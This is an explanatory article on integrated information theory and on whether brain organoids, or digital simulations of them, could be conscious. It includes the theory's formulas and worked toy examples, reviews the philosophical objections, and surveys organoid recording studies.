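# Integrated information theory on brain organoids and digital simulations of them

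## What does integrated information theory say about an organoid and about a simulation of it?

Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed the integrated information theory (IIT) of consciousness in the early 2000s. IIT identifies consciousness with a physical system's causal power over itself, meaning how much the system as a whole constrains its own past and future beyond what its parts would do separately. Tononi and his collaborators write the quantity of consciousness as Φ (phi). In principle, any physical system has a value of Φ, whether it is a brain, a circuit board or tissue in a dish.

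Integrated information theory (IIT) implies that a neural organoid and a digital simulation of it could differ in experience even if they behave identically. A neural organoid is a millimetre-sized tissue of living neurons that researchers grow from stem cells. According to IIT, it could have some experience if its neurons influence one another in the right way. A conventional digital computer, a clocked machine whose processor fetches instructions and data from memory, would have almost none while simulating the organoid, even with a better program.

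### The tissue and the program

Researchers grow neural organoids from embryonic stem cells or from adult cells that they have turned back into stem cells. The cells multiply, specialize and arrange themselves into tissue that resembles parts of the early brain. Owen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids*, reported that organoids are a few millimetres in size and contain up to tens of millions of neurons. Koch (2020), in *Consciousness in Neural Chimeras & Organoids*, gave a lower maximum of about a million cells after nine to twelve months of growth. Both figures are far below the roughly 86 billion neurons in an adult human brain.

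Organoids are electrically active without prompting. For *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids* (2022), researchers laid half-millimetre organoid slices on electrode arrays. The slices began to fire within about two weeks, and by about six months they were firing in synchronized bursts. UC Santa Cruz (2025) reported that van der Molen and colleagues found structure in the earliest firing, before the tissue had received outside input. They attribute the firing sequences to an architecture that forms during development without needing experience.

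Some organoid activity resembles the brain waves of preterm babies closely enough that a program trained on the babies' recordings could estimate an organoid's age. Owen and colleagues report that result but add that it does not show the same subjective states in both. An August 2026 review, *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, describes the activity as immature and simplified. Organoids also have no body. A 2025 review, *Development of spontaneous and sensory evoked network activity in rodent cerebral cortex*, points out that neurons in a dish get no sensory input, cannot act on anything and lack the chemical systems that regulate a whole brain. There are partial exceptions, since some organoids have grown primitive light-sensitive structures and experimenters can stimulate neurons through electrodes.

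The organoid is one kind of neuron culture, which is any living network of neurons in a dish. Flat cultures are easier to record from, and the best computer models are of those. Barabino, Callegari and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Afferent Connectivity Drives Population-Wide Bursting Dynamics in a Computational Model*, built one for a flat culture of human stem-cell-derived neurons. It has 100 model neurons. For each of them the program keeps a membrane voltage V, the fractions of ion channels that are open, and the state of the synapses. Every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time it adds up the currents through the channels, the current arriving from other neurons and a random noise term, and then computes the next voltage:

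V(t + Δt) = V(t) + (Δt / C) × (sum of the currents)

Here C is the membrane capacitance and Δt is the 0.1-millisecond time step. A voltage that reaches 0 millivolts counts as a spike. After a delay that depends on distance, typically a few milliseconds, the spike opens channels in the neurons downstream, which changes their currents. A run of 305 simulated seconds takes about three million steps.

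At one noise setting, the simulated neurons burst about 3.5 times a minute for about 1.2 seconds at a time, compared with 3.5 times a minute and 1.1 seconds in the dish. After further tuning, Barabino and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between six simulated networks and six real cultures in firing rate, burst rate, burst length or spikes per burst. With six of each, the test would detect only large differences. The match is purely statistical, since no model neuron stands for a particular cell and the program does not predict when a given cell will fire.

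The model they adapted had passed a harder test. In *An in silico and in vitro human neuronal network model*, Doorn, van Hugte and colleagues (2023) used drugs to block ion channels in the dish and weakened or removed the corresponding channels in the model, without retuning anything else. Blocking one type of receptor shortened the bursts in both, and blocking another abolished them in both, although the remaining firing fell by different amounts. This kind of agreement is stronger evidence than a matching burst rate because it covers how the network behaves under conditions that weren't used to fit the model.

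A 2026 systematic review, *Cell-Based Computational Models of Organoids*, found relatively few computational models of neural organoids. *Complex activity and short-term plasticity of human cerebral organoids*, from 2024, includes a simplified network that mimics the frequent bursting of two organoids joined by axons. The 2021 framework *BCNNM* can grow a virtual organoid-like structure of up to a million cells from a single stem cell, but it focuses on how the tissue forms and models only basic dynamics afterward. A program that simulates a real organoid neuron by neuron is therefore still a thought experiment. The argument about consciousness doesn't require such a program to exist, because IIT's conclusion about simulation assumes a perfect one.

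### Functional equivalence

A system is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that system. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, writing in 1974, and Koch used the same definition, which includes any experience. Consciousness in this sense is separate from intelligence and learning. In 2022 Brett Kagan of the company Cortical Labs and colleagues reported that a flat layer of neurons had learned to play a simple video game, and they called its behaviour sentient. Matthew Owen, the philosopher who led the 2023 paper, takes "sentient" there to mean only that the cells adapted to stimuli, much as a recommendation algorithm does.

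Two systems are functionally equivalent when they go through corresponding states and give the same outputs for the same inputs. A faithful simulation would be functionally equivalent to its organoid. Each pattern of firing in the tissue would match a set of numbers in the computer's memory, and any pulse that could be sent through an electrode would have the same consequences in both, even if nobody ever sends it.

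Whether that settles the question of consciousness depends on whether computational functionalism is true. This is the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever performs them. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) defines it more strictly, as the thesis that such computations are both necessary and sufficient. On either definition, if the organoid or its faithful simulation is conscious because of the computations it performs, so is the other. A functionalist need not think either of them is conscious, and may well suspect that a few million untrained neurons compute nothing of the relevant kind.

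According to IIT, consciousness depends on a system's causal power. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that this power depends on the system's physical connections, regardless of what is running virtually at a higher level. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives the example of three small systems that count coins. They behave identically, but their internal wiring differs, so they also differ in how much integrated information they have and in which of their parts belong together as one entity.

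### The verdict on the organoid

Owen and colleagues give the clearest application of IIT to organoids. Their account of the theory is probably fair, because co-author Matteo Grasso belongs to Tononi's laboratory in Wisconsin and helped to edit the part on IIT. According to their account of IIT, organoids, like every other kind of system, are "conscious if and only if they exemplify a global maxima of Φ". This means that some group of neurons in the tissue must influence one another so thoroughly that the group has more integrated information (Φ) than any other group that overlaps it. The higher the group's Φ, the more conscious the organoid is.

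Owen and colleagues leave this claim conditional and say they will not answer whether organoids are conscious. They think that the number of neurons matters less than whether the neurons project back to one another, and that measuring Φ in an organoid would require technology nobody has. Tononi had been no more definite. In *Consciousness*, an essay on which systems have experience, Tononi and Koch (2014) raise organoids as a question, in a list of hard cases that also includes cephalopods and bees.

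Christof Koch, a prominent advocate of IIT and Tononi's co-author, sounded much more negative in public. In August 2020, when he was chief scientist of the MindScope Program at the Allen Institute, he told the US National Academies that there was "no reason to believe" that the organoids of that year were "conscious in any meaningful sense". The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Koch put the sentence under the heading "Current Consensus" and took it from a manuscript he had written with nine others. The stated reason was what scientists know about the brain basis of consciousness, and the slides do not mention Φ. The phrase "in any meaningful sense" also leaves room for the faint experience that IIT attributes to very simple things. Tononi and Koch accept, for example, that a light sensor wired to a single bit of memory would have a modicum of experience.

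Still, the statement is useful because it shows that a leading proponent of the theory saw no reason to think that much was going on in the organoids of 2020. He added that stem-cell biology might yet produce organoids with features that count as hallmarks of consciousness in a human brain, so his judgement applies only to the organoids of that time. Opinions still differ. In December 2025, in Undark's *Why Lab-Grown Brain Cells Might Never Become Conscious*, Owen reported growing more doubtful about organoid consciousness the longer he worked on the subject, though he still thought consciousness far likelier in organoids than in AI. His doubt is about whether consciousness belongs only to whole subjects, which a piece of tissue may not be, and has little to do with Φ. According to Weiler (2026), in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*, the neuroscientist Lucia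 Melloni thinks that researchers can test a clump of cells for a mind even though nobody can question it.

### The verdict on the simulation

Tononi and Koch, who developed the theory, are more direct and confident about simulations than about organoids. In the abstract of their 2014 essay, they assert that digital computers, even ones running faithful simulations of the human brain, "would experience next to nothing". *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls this a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism. The description fits, since the simulation Tononi and Koch have in mind reproduces the biophysics of individual synapses and neurons as well as the person's behaviour.

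Tononi and Koch's argument has two steps, the first of which separates the simulated brain from the machine. A computer that simulates a giant star does not bend space-time as the star would, because the star's mass exists only as a number in the program. They hold that causal power is like mass, so a simulated brain has only a simulated Φ. A functionalist will reply that consciousness may be more like arithmetic, where a simulated sum is still a sum. The analogy alone does not show which view is right.

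The second step concerns the machine, which is as real as any brain and must have some Φ of its own. Finding it requires examining how the physical components, such as transistors, affect one another. "We suspect", they write, that the computer "would likely not form a large complex of high Φ" (a complex is a set of parts that qualifies as a single conscious entity). They expect it to break up into many tiny complexes, because each component in digital circuitry takes input from few others and passes output to few others. They present this conclusion in the abstract as an implication of the theory, but in the text as a well-motivated guess about hardware.

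Later statements keep some of the caution. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that the computer would "likely" not form one causal entity, whatever software it runs. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* claims that computers could in principle emulate any human function without experiencing anything, "or at least anything resembling" human experience in quantity and quality. In 2024, Findlay and colleagues went further and worked through an example in which a basic stored-program computer fully simulates another small system. They concluded that functional equivalence does not guarantee equivalent experience, whatever function the simulated system performs.

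None of these passages is about an organoid, but their reasoning depends on the computer and would apply equally to a program that simulated a brain, an organoid or the weather. "Next to nothing" still allows for some experience. Under IIT, if the computer breaks up into many minute complexes, each has its own tiny amount of experience, and none of them corresponds to the organoid. The simulation does not create a single subject with the organoid's experience, if the organoid has any. If the organoid also turned out to consist of many small, barely integrated clusters, the difference in experience between it and the computer might be slight.

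No study appears to have calculated Φ for an organoid and for a computer simulating it. Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, note that Φ itself is computable only for very small model systems. In the closest work on living cells, *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025) tracked a proxy for integrated information in twelve flat cultures as the neurons learned to tell apart two hidden sources of electrical stimulation. The proxy rose early in training and then fell back or levelled off. Mayama and colleagues explicitly limit their claims to such proxies, offer no evidence of consciousness, and did not analyse a computer. Findlay and colleagues did analyse a computer, but it simulated only a handful of on–off logical units.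 The contrast between the organoid and its simulation therefore combines a conditional claim about living tissue with an argument about computer hardware, each from a separate line of work.

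## How does the theory decide whether a physical system is conscious?

IIT starts from experience, whereas most neurobiological theories of consciousness start from experiments and look for the brain processes that accompany experience. Tononi and his collaborators try to list the properties that every possible experience has, and then work out what a physical system would need in order to account for them. The current version, IIT 4.0, turns those requirements into a calculation.

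### Axioms and postulates

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* starts from a "zeroth" axiom, that experience exists. Five more axioms describe what every experience is like. Each axiom has a matching postulate, a condition that a physical system must meet to be conscious. The postulates are about cause–effect power. On this view, a thing exists physically if it can change other things and they can change it.

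| Property | Axiom: every experience... | Postulate: the system must... |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | exists | consist of units that can both undergo and cause changes |
| Intrinsicality | exists for itself | have this power over itself |
| Information | is specific: this one | single out one cause state and one effect state by being in its present state |
| Integration | is a unified whole | do so as a whole, in a way that separate parts could not |
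| Exclusion | is definite: this whole, no more and no less | do so as one definite set of units |
| Composition | has structure: distinctions and the relations between them | contain subsets of units with their own causes and effects, which can overlap |

When someone wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body, the experience exists for that person, and it is this particular experience rather than another. Its left and right halves appear together as one experience. It leaves out the wall behind the person's head. Within it, the body is on the bed and the bed is in the room.

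Tononi and his collaborators left many features of experience off the list, including space, the flow of time, emotion and a sense of self, because they find it conceivable that an experience could lack any one of them. They think people actually have such experiences in dreams, in meditation or under drugs. They also hold that the postulates are both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Under IIT, an organoid's lack of a body or a self therefore matters only if it changes how the neurons affect one another.

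Tononi and his collaborators get from the axioms to the postulates by what they call an inference to a good explanation, not by logic alone, and they make further assumptions, such as that a world exists independently of anyone's experience. Two extra principles then shape the mathematics. Under the principle of maximal existence, when several candidates compete, the one that exists is the one with the most of the relevant causal power, so the calculation often takes a maximum. Under the principle of minimal existence, nothing exists more than its weakest point allows, so the calculation sometimes takes a minimum.

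### Units and their transition probabilities

*IIT Wiki Version 1.0* (Hendren et al., 2024) divides the calculation into six steps, one for each row of the table. In the first, the investigator describes the system as a set of units, each with two or more states that someone could observe and set. In a neuron culture, each neuron might be a unit that is on if it fires within a window of some milliseconds and off otherwise. Units can also be larger or smaller than a neuron, and IIT has a rule for choosing among them.

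The investigator then needs the transition probability matrix, which gives the probability that each state will be followed by each possible next state. A system of n two-state units has 2ⁿ states, so the matrix has 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns. To fill in a row, the investigator would set the whole system to one state, let it run for one step, record the resulting state, and repeat this enough times to estimate the probabilities.

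Building the matrix requires intervening on the system, not just watching it run. Two neurons that always fire together may affect each other, or a third neuron may be driving both, and only intervening can tell these cases apart. A system may also never enter some of its possible states on its own, yet the matrix must have a row for each of them. With only two states per neuron, three neurons would take eight rows, and the 100-neuron simulated culture described earlier would take more than 10³⁰.

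According to IIT, the matrix fully describes a system's causal power, so what the units are made of makes no further difference. The method also assumes that, given the present state, the units respond independently of one another, so the probability of a joint next state is the product of the probabilities for the individual units.

In the second step, the investigator picks a candidate, which can be any subset of the units, and treats everything outside it as background. To calculate effects, the investigator holds the outside units in their present state. To calculate causes, the investigator averages over the earlier states the outside units might have been in, giving more weight to those more likely to have led to the present state. In both cases, the outside units' influence does not count toward the candidate's power over itself.

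### The cause and effect states

Suppose the candidate is now in state s. For any possible next state x, IIT 4.0 defines

intrinsic effect information = p(x | s) × log₂ [ p(x | s) / p(x) ]

Here p(x | s) is the probability that x follows when an experimenter sets the candidate to s. The chance level, p(x), is the probability of x averaged equally over all the candidate's possible starting states. The logarithm measures how far being in s raises the probability of x above chance, and it increases by one each time that probability doubles. The factor in front of the logarithm makes the result smaller when s could lead to several states. The result is measured in ibits (intrinsic bits).

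For a possible previous state y, the matching formula is

intrinsic cause information = q(y | s) × log₂ [ p(s | y) / p(s) ]

Here p(s | y) is the probability that y leads to s, and p(s) is the average of that probability over all possible previous states. The factor q(y | s) is the probability that the previous state was y, given that the present state is s. By Bayes' rule, with all previous states assumed equally likely beforehand, it equals p(s | y) divided by the sum of p(s | y′) over every possible previous state y′.

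In IIT's vocabulary, the candidate "specifies" an effect state and a cause state. The effect state is the possible next state with the most intrinsic effect information, and the cause state is the possible previous state with the most intrinsic cause information. These may differ from the states that actually come next and came before, because outside influences also affect what happens.

Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, show how easily noise and redundancy reduce a system's intrinsic cause and effect information. They began with four units that followed four different rules without error. Each of the 16 states led to exactly one state and came from exactly one, so the present state raised the probability of its effect from 1/16 to 1, and the system had 4 ibits each of cause and effect information. When they made a single unit follow its rule only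 60% of the time, both values fell to 1.95. In another variant, they gave two units the same rule. The system was still deterministic, but two different past states could now have led to the present one, so the intrinsic cause information fell to 1.5 ibits.

### The weakest cut

A candidate can have a lot of intrinsic information without being a single thing. Two unconnected switches that each hold their own position have 2 ibits in total, but they are still two separate things. The fourth step is meant to rule out such cases. The investigator cuts the candidate into parts and calculates how much of its power over itself disappears.

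To cut a connection is to replace its signal with noise, so that the receiving unit responds as if the sending unit were equally likely to be in any of its states. A cut divides the candidate into two or more parts and severs each part's inputs, its outputs or both. For a given cut θ,

φe(θ) = p(x′ | s) × log₂ [ p(x′ | s) / pθ(x′ | s) ]

φc(θ) = q(y′ | s) × log₂ [ p(s | y′) / pθ(s | y′) ]

φs(θ) = the smaller of φe(θ) and φc(θ)

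The states x′ and y′ are the effect and cause states from the previous step, and pθ is the corresponding probability after the cut. Negative logarithms count as zero. The theory uses the smaller value because the system must be irreducible both in how it affects itself and in how it is affected by itself.

There are usually many possible cuts, and IIT 4.0 uses the one with the lowest φs(θ) / N(θ), where N(θ) is the number of possible connections that the cut severs, whether or not the system has them. Marshall and colleagues proved that N(θ) is the most that any system could lose across that cut. Dividing by N(θ) keeps the search from choosing a cut that splits off a single unit just because systems tend to lose less across small cuts. The candidate's φs is the value of φs(θ) for the chosen cut, without the division.

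In one set of examples, integrated information was 48.1% of intrinsic information in a symmetrical network of four units, 21.2% when the units formed two tight pairs with weak links between them, and 10.0% when three strongly connected units had weaker links to the fourth.

### A loop and a chain

The calculation is short enough to do by hand for two units, A and B, that are each on or off. The state "10" means that A is on and B is off. In the loop, each unit copies the other's last state. In the chain, B copies A's last state, but A turns on or off at random, with equal probability, regardless of B.

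| Present state (A, B) | Next state in the loop | Next state in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 or 10, equally likely |
| 01 | 10 | 00 or 10, equally likely |
| 10 | 01 | 01 or 11, equally likely |
| 11 | 11 | 01 or 11, equally likely |

In this example, both pairs are in state 10. The loop's next state is certain to be 01. Only one of the four possible starting states leads to 01, so its chance level is 1/4, and the intrinsic effect information is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 ibits. The loop's previous state must also have been 01, so the intrinsic cause information is 2 ibits too.

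The chain's next state is 01 or 11, each with probability 1/2, against a chance level of 1/4. Each therefore has intrinsic effect information of ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½ ibit. The cause states 00 and 01 also tie, at ½ ibit each. Under IIT 4.0, a tie goes to the state that gives the higher integrated information. In the chain, the choice makes no difference, as the cuts below show.

So the chain does have some causal power over itself. It differs from the loop in how it responds to the three cuts.

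| Cut | Possible connections severed | φs(θ) in the loop | Loop, per connection | φs(θ) in the chain | Chain, per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| B to A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | ½ | ¼ |

Cutting the connection from A to B makes B's next state equally likely to be 0 or 1. The probability of 01 drops from 1 to 1/2, a loss of 1 ibit, and the cause side loses the same amount. By symmetry, cutting from B to A also loses 1 ibit, and cutting both ways loses 2. Dividing each loss by the number of possible connections cut gives 1 ibit for all three cuts. Under IIT 4.0, such a tie goes to the cut with the largest loss before division. Here that is the two-way cut, so the loop has a φs of 2 ibits.

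The opposite rule would have given 1 ibit, which is still above zero. The exact value of φs is much more sensitive to small changes than its sign is. If B miscopies A just once in a hundred steps, the tie disappears, the cut from A to B becomes the weakest, and φs falls from 2 ibits to about 0.98.

In the chain, B has no connection to A, so the cut from B to A leaves every probability unchanged. The logarithm is therefore log₂ 1, and the loss is zero whichever of the tied states one uses. Every other cut gives a larger loss, so the chain's φs is zero. More reliable copying or additional units would not raise φs if the network remained feed-forward, because any feed-forward network can be divided by a one-way cut against the flow that removes no connections. In general, φs is zero unless every unit can influence every other, directly or through other units.

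The chain's φs is zero only if one-way cuts are allowed. If investigators had to cut both directions at once, it would be ½ ibit. Marshall and colleagues defend one-way cuts by arguing that a part which receives signals but never sends any back, like B here, does not help determine what the rest does and so does not belong to the whole. The argument is reasonable, but the zero depends on accepting its view of what should count as a whole.

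### Which set of units is the conscious one

According to IIT, only complexes are conscious, and a positive φs does not by itself make the loop a complex. Many overlapping sets of units in a brain or a dish may have positive values, so the fifth step applies the rule of exclusion to choose between them. The set with the highest φs is a complex, and every set that shares a unit with it is excluded. The investigator then repeats the search among the remaining units.

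If the loop is not part of a larger system, the only other candidates for a complex are A alone and B alone. Neither affects its own next state, so both have a φs of zero and the pair is a complex. The chain contains no complex, but a system with a φs of zero can still contain one. If A in the chain copied its own last state, the pair would still have a φs of zero, but A could be a one-unit complex.

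A three-unit example in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* illustrates the rule. The full set of three has a φs of 0.13, but two of the units have 0.17 together, and one of those has 0.04 alone. The pair is therefore the complex. The set of three is integrated and may well behave as a unit to an outside observer, but under IIT it has no experience of its own. If its φs had been 0.18, it would have been the complex instead of the pair.

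Sets of units are compared only with sets they overlap, so one network can contain several complexes. Marshall and colleagues built an eight-unit network that separated into a single unit with a strong connection to itself (φs of 0.49), a cluster of five (0.12) and a pair (0.06). All three are complexes, so under IIT the network contains three separate subjects. If overlapping sets tie for the highest φs, none of them is definite enough to be a complex, and the search continues without them. The highest φs also determines the grain, meaning whether the units are neurons, parts of neurons or groups of neurons, and how long a time step lasts.

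Even recurrent wiring throughout an organoid would therefore not show that the whole tissue is a single subject, because a tightly connected cluster within it might have a higher φs than the whole. The rest of the tissue would then be background.

### The cause–effect structure and Φ

So far the investigator has used φs only to identify which sets of units are conscious. In the sixth step, the investigator "unfolds" a complex into its cause–effect structure to determine how conscious it is and what its experience is like.

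The investigator goes through every subset of the complex's units, from single units up to the whole complex. For each subset, the investigator uses formulas much like those above to find the units whose previous state it constrains most irreducibly (its cause) and the units whose next state it constrains most irreducibly (its effect). A subset together with its cause and effect is a distinction, and its integrated information is φd. The distinction counts only if φd is above zero and its cause and effect agree with the cause and effect states of the whole complex.

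Distinctions can also overlap. If the causes or effects of two or more of them require the same unit to be in the same state, a relation binds them together. A relation can also bind the cause of a single distinction to its effect. Its integrated information, φr, is the number of units they share multiplied by the smallest φd per unit among the distinctions involved. Adding everything up gives

Φ = (sum of all φd) + (sum of all φr)

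The loop in state 10 has two distinctions, each with a φd of 1 ibit. Because A is on, B must have been on before and will be on next. Because B is off, A must have been off before and will be off next. The pair AB adds no distinction, since the two units considered separately account for everything it does. The cause and effect of each distinction concern the same unit in the same state, so each distinction also has a relation to itself worth 1 ibit. The two distinctions and two relations add up to a Φ of 4 ibits.

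Φ can be very large even in a small system. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, a ring of six slightly noisy units, each copying its neighbour, has a φs of 1.74 ibits and a Φ of 7.65 ibits. Six units connected as a lattice, with varied links among them, have a Φ of 6,747 ibits. The lattice has 24 distinctions out of a possible 63 and more than 600,000 relations, whereas in the ring only the single units form distinctions and few of those overlap. Systems with the same φs can also differ widely in Φ. Two of the three coin-counting systems mentioned earlier have a φs of exactly 2 ibits, but Φ is 21.01 ibits in one and 3.64 ibits in the other.

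IIT identifies the experience with the whole structure of distinctions and relations, and the amount of consciousness with Φ. Whether an organoid's neurons form a complex at all, which depends on φs, is therefore a separate question from how much experience the complex would have. Owen and colleagues use the symbol Φ for both quantities in their condition for organoids, a global maximum of Φ.

IIT 3.0, presented in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014), used a different measure of information and had no explicit relations. It tested integration after composition, and its Φ covered only the distinctions affected by the weakest cut. Some recent work still uses IIT 3.0, including *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network* (2026), so the Φ values in that work are not comparable with those above.

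### Silent and disabled units

These formulas compare what follows from a system's present state with what would have followed from its other possible states, rather than measuring how active the system is. A unit that is off can therefore matter as much as one that is on.

If the loop is in state 00, both units are off, and they stay off because each copies the other. Although the system's state never changes, its φs is still 2 ibits, because B being off causes A to be off at the next step, and A would have turned on if B had been on.

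If B is locked in the off position, the pair is still in state 00, but A can no longer affect B. Cutting the connection from A to B then changes nothing, so φs falls to zero. The working B corresponds to a neuron that is silent but could have fired, and the locked B to a neuron that cannot fire.

The same contrast appears in a five-unit example in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. With one particular unit on, the complex has 21 distinctions and a Φ of 10.79 ibits. Turning that unit off changes many of the distinctions and raises Φ somewhat. Disabling it shrinks the complex to four units, with 14 distinctions and a Φ of 3.31 ibits.

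According to the theory, activity without causal power does not contribute to consciousness. Started in state 10, the loop alternates between 10 and 01. An experimenter could make two unconnected units alternate in the same way by driving each from outside, and a recording would show no difference between the two pairs. But the next state of the unconnected units would not depend on their current state, so the probability of each next state would equal its chance level and both kinds of intrinsic information would be zero.

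Under IIT, an organoid's synchronized bursts therefore cannot by themselves settle whether it is conscious, though they give clues to how its neurons affect one another. The theory also predicts that silent neurons contribute to human experience as long as they could have fired. Albantakis (2025) reports in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that an experiment is testing this prediction.

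### The dispute over the axioms

Someone can accept the arithmetic and still doubt that it has anything to do with consciousness. The best-known challenge is the philosopher Tim Bayne's *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness* (2018). Bayne was responding to version 3.0 of the theory, which grouped the axioms slightly differently but made similar claims. According to The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne*, he required an axiom to be self-evidently true of all consciousness and to narrow down what a theory of consciousness can look like. He argued that every IIT axiom fails at least one of these conditions.

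The axiom that experience exists intrinsically can be read in two ways. If it means only that consciousness is real, it rules out very little, because nearly every theory already agrees. If it means that an experience depends on nothing outside the system, it is not self-evident, because some philosophers hold that what we experience depends partly on our history and surroundings. The second reading matters for brain organoids, which have never had the usual kind of surroundings.

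Bayne had similar doubts about integration. It seems conceivable that one organism could have several centres of consciousness, and when someone hears a tone while their foot hurts, introspection may not reveal whether they are having one experience or two. He proposed starting instead from properties that are found together in conscious creatures and looking for the mechanism that explains why.

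In *axioms and postulates*, a set of answers to common questions, IIT's proponents concede that the axioms are "not necessarily self-evident" but insist that they are irrefutable. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* defends the integration axiom by arguing that anyone who tries to imagine an experience that is not unified ends up imagining two unified experiences.

This answers the case of several centres of consciousness. But if every apparent counterexample is reinterpreted as two unified experiences, the axiom starts to look like a rule for counting experiences. Bayne's second complaint is that such a rule does little to determine which physical systems have experiences at all.

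A critic could accept all the axioms and still reject the formulas. The axiom that experience is unified, for example, does not imply that one should use one-way cuts, divide by the number of possible connections, or choose the larger value in a tie. Tononi and his collaborators have reasons for these choices, many of them based on the two principles of existence.

The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch defended the axioms more modestly in The Brains Blog's symposium, suggesting that they need only seem evident to people who examine their own experience. Most of the philosophers whom Bayne cites reject them for reasons other than their own experience, such as a wish to fit consciousness into the rest of science. Mørch accepted that people can misjudge their experience, so the axioms also need support from tests of the postulates in humans and similar animals. Colin Klein, another philosopher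 in the symposium, was less convinced and thought that IIT's weak point had always been the connection between its models and real brains.

Mørch thinks that the human and animal evidence is too narrow to justify extending the postulates to very different systems, and that the axioms must supply the rest of the justification. An organoid and a computer simulating it are both very different from the humans and animals studied, so on her account the verdicts on them depend more on the axioms than the verdict on an awake human does.

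## Why could living neurons in a dish meet the theory's conditions?

Under IIT, a neuron culture is a candidate for consciousness because its cells affect one another, and whether it qualifies depends on how they do so. None of the theory's conditions is specific to neurons. Published recordings give good evidence that organoids meet the first two conditions, existence and intrinsicality. The evidence on the others is much weaker.

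### Causal power inside the tissue

Existence and intrinsicality require units that can change one another's states, and the neurons in an organoid clearly can. In *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids*, Sharf, van der Molen and colleagues gave four organoid slices drugs that block the main receptors through which neurons excite and inhibit one another. Firing fell by 72% on average, so most of it depended on signals between the cells. Because the researchers intervened, this is better evidence than a recording of cells that fire together.

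The slices had no senses, but IIT does not require any. Lavazza (2020) explains in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* that the theory's proponents point to dreamers, who are paralysed and largely cut off from the world but still have vivid experiences.

An organoid's response to a stimulus also depends on its state. Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, placed three organoids on arrays of 4,096 electrodes and gave each one ten identical pulses per session, 30 seconds apart. In an organoid already stimulated on earlier days, the first pulse on day 7 set off about 37,000 extra spikes, compared with an average of about 8,500 over all ten pulses. IIT would lead one to look for this dependence on what the tissue has just been through, although synapses that weaken with use could produce the same decline in a feed-forward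 network.

### Loops between neurons

Integration requires that influence can return to where it started. To map the connections, Sharf and colleagues looked for pairs of neurons in which one tended to fire just before the other. The delay averaged 4.7 milliseconds, about as long as a signal takes to cross a synapse. About 15% of the neurons mostly sent signals, 22% mostly received them, and 63%, which the researchers called brokers, did a good deal of both.

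Sharf and colleagues' map, with its many brokers, is compatible with extensive loops in the tissue but does not demonstrate them. The middle neuron in a one-way chain of three is a broker, but the chain has a φs of zero. Two neurons can also fire in sequence because a third drives both with different delays. And Sharf and colleagues left out the pairs whose timing suggested influence in both directions, which matter most for IIT and made up about 7% of the connections they identified.

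Nadimi and colleagues tried to trace how activity spread from the electrodes they stimulated, but found no measurable spread. Activity in distant parts of the organoid peaked at practically the same time as in nearby ones, within tens of milliseconds. They consider this consistent with dense recurrent connections. They also tried to work out which sites influenced which, but ten pulses per session were too few for a reliable answer.

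Connections also seem to multiply as a culture matures. *Electrophysiological development and functional plasticity in dissociated human cerebral organoids* describes networks that researchers grew from broken-up organoids of six cell lines. Between day 6 and day 37, measures of connectivity rose fairly consistently, while the average firing rate rose significantly in only three of the six lines. A culture's firing rate is therefore a poor guide to its connectivity, even when connectivity is measured by correlations, as it was here.

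### The cortex and the cerebellum

The number of neurons is a poor guide too. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, has about four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex. Yet damage to the cerebellum does not seem to affect consciousness, according to *Consciousness and complexity*, whereas widespread damage to the cortex and its connections can abolish it.

IIT attributes the difference between the cortex and the cerebellum to their wiring. The cortex has many specialized parts that interact quickly with one another. The cerebellum consists of small modules that take in signals and pass on results largely independently, without loops of excitation, so it would form many small complexes at most.

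Tononi (2004) illustrated this in *An information integration theory of consciousness* with small simulated networks and an early measure of Φ. In the networks with the highest values, 74 bits, each unit had its own pattern of connections and could reach every other unit. Φ dropped considerably when Tononi made the connections uniform or rearranged them into small modules. A network of 24 units in three tight modules formed three complexes of 20 bits each. Adding more such modules would produce more complexes, but no larger ones.

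Scientists already knew about the cerebellum when Tononi devised the theory, so this explanation, though attractive, supports it less strongly than a successful prediction would. *Consciousness and complexity* adds that researchers still need to confirm the difference between the two kinds of circuit by experiment.

An organoid with ten million neurons could resemble either structure. Most of the organoids in these studies consist of cortical tissue, but their anatomy is far from that of a real cortex. In *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet*, Kosik (2024) points out that they lack the enlarged upper layers of the human cortex, which contain much of its most intricate local circuitry. Kosik, who also worked on the 2022 recordings with Sharf, doubts that present organoids satisfy any leading theory of consciousness, with the "possible, albeit dubious, exception of IIT". IIT may be an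 exception because it requires a certain causal structure but no particular anatomy, so the missing layers count against an organoid only if its tissue can't produce that structure another way.

### Bursts and seizures

During a generalized seizure, neurons across the brain fire intensely and in synchrony, and the person loses consciousness. Tononi and Koch attribute this loss to interactions that have become weak or highly stereotyped. In 2004, Tononi gave a similar account of deep sleep. In a computer model of the sleeping cortex, the neurons were either all firing or all silent, and the network responded the same way whatever the researchers did to it.

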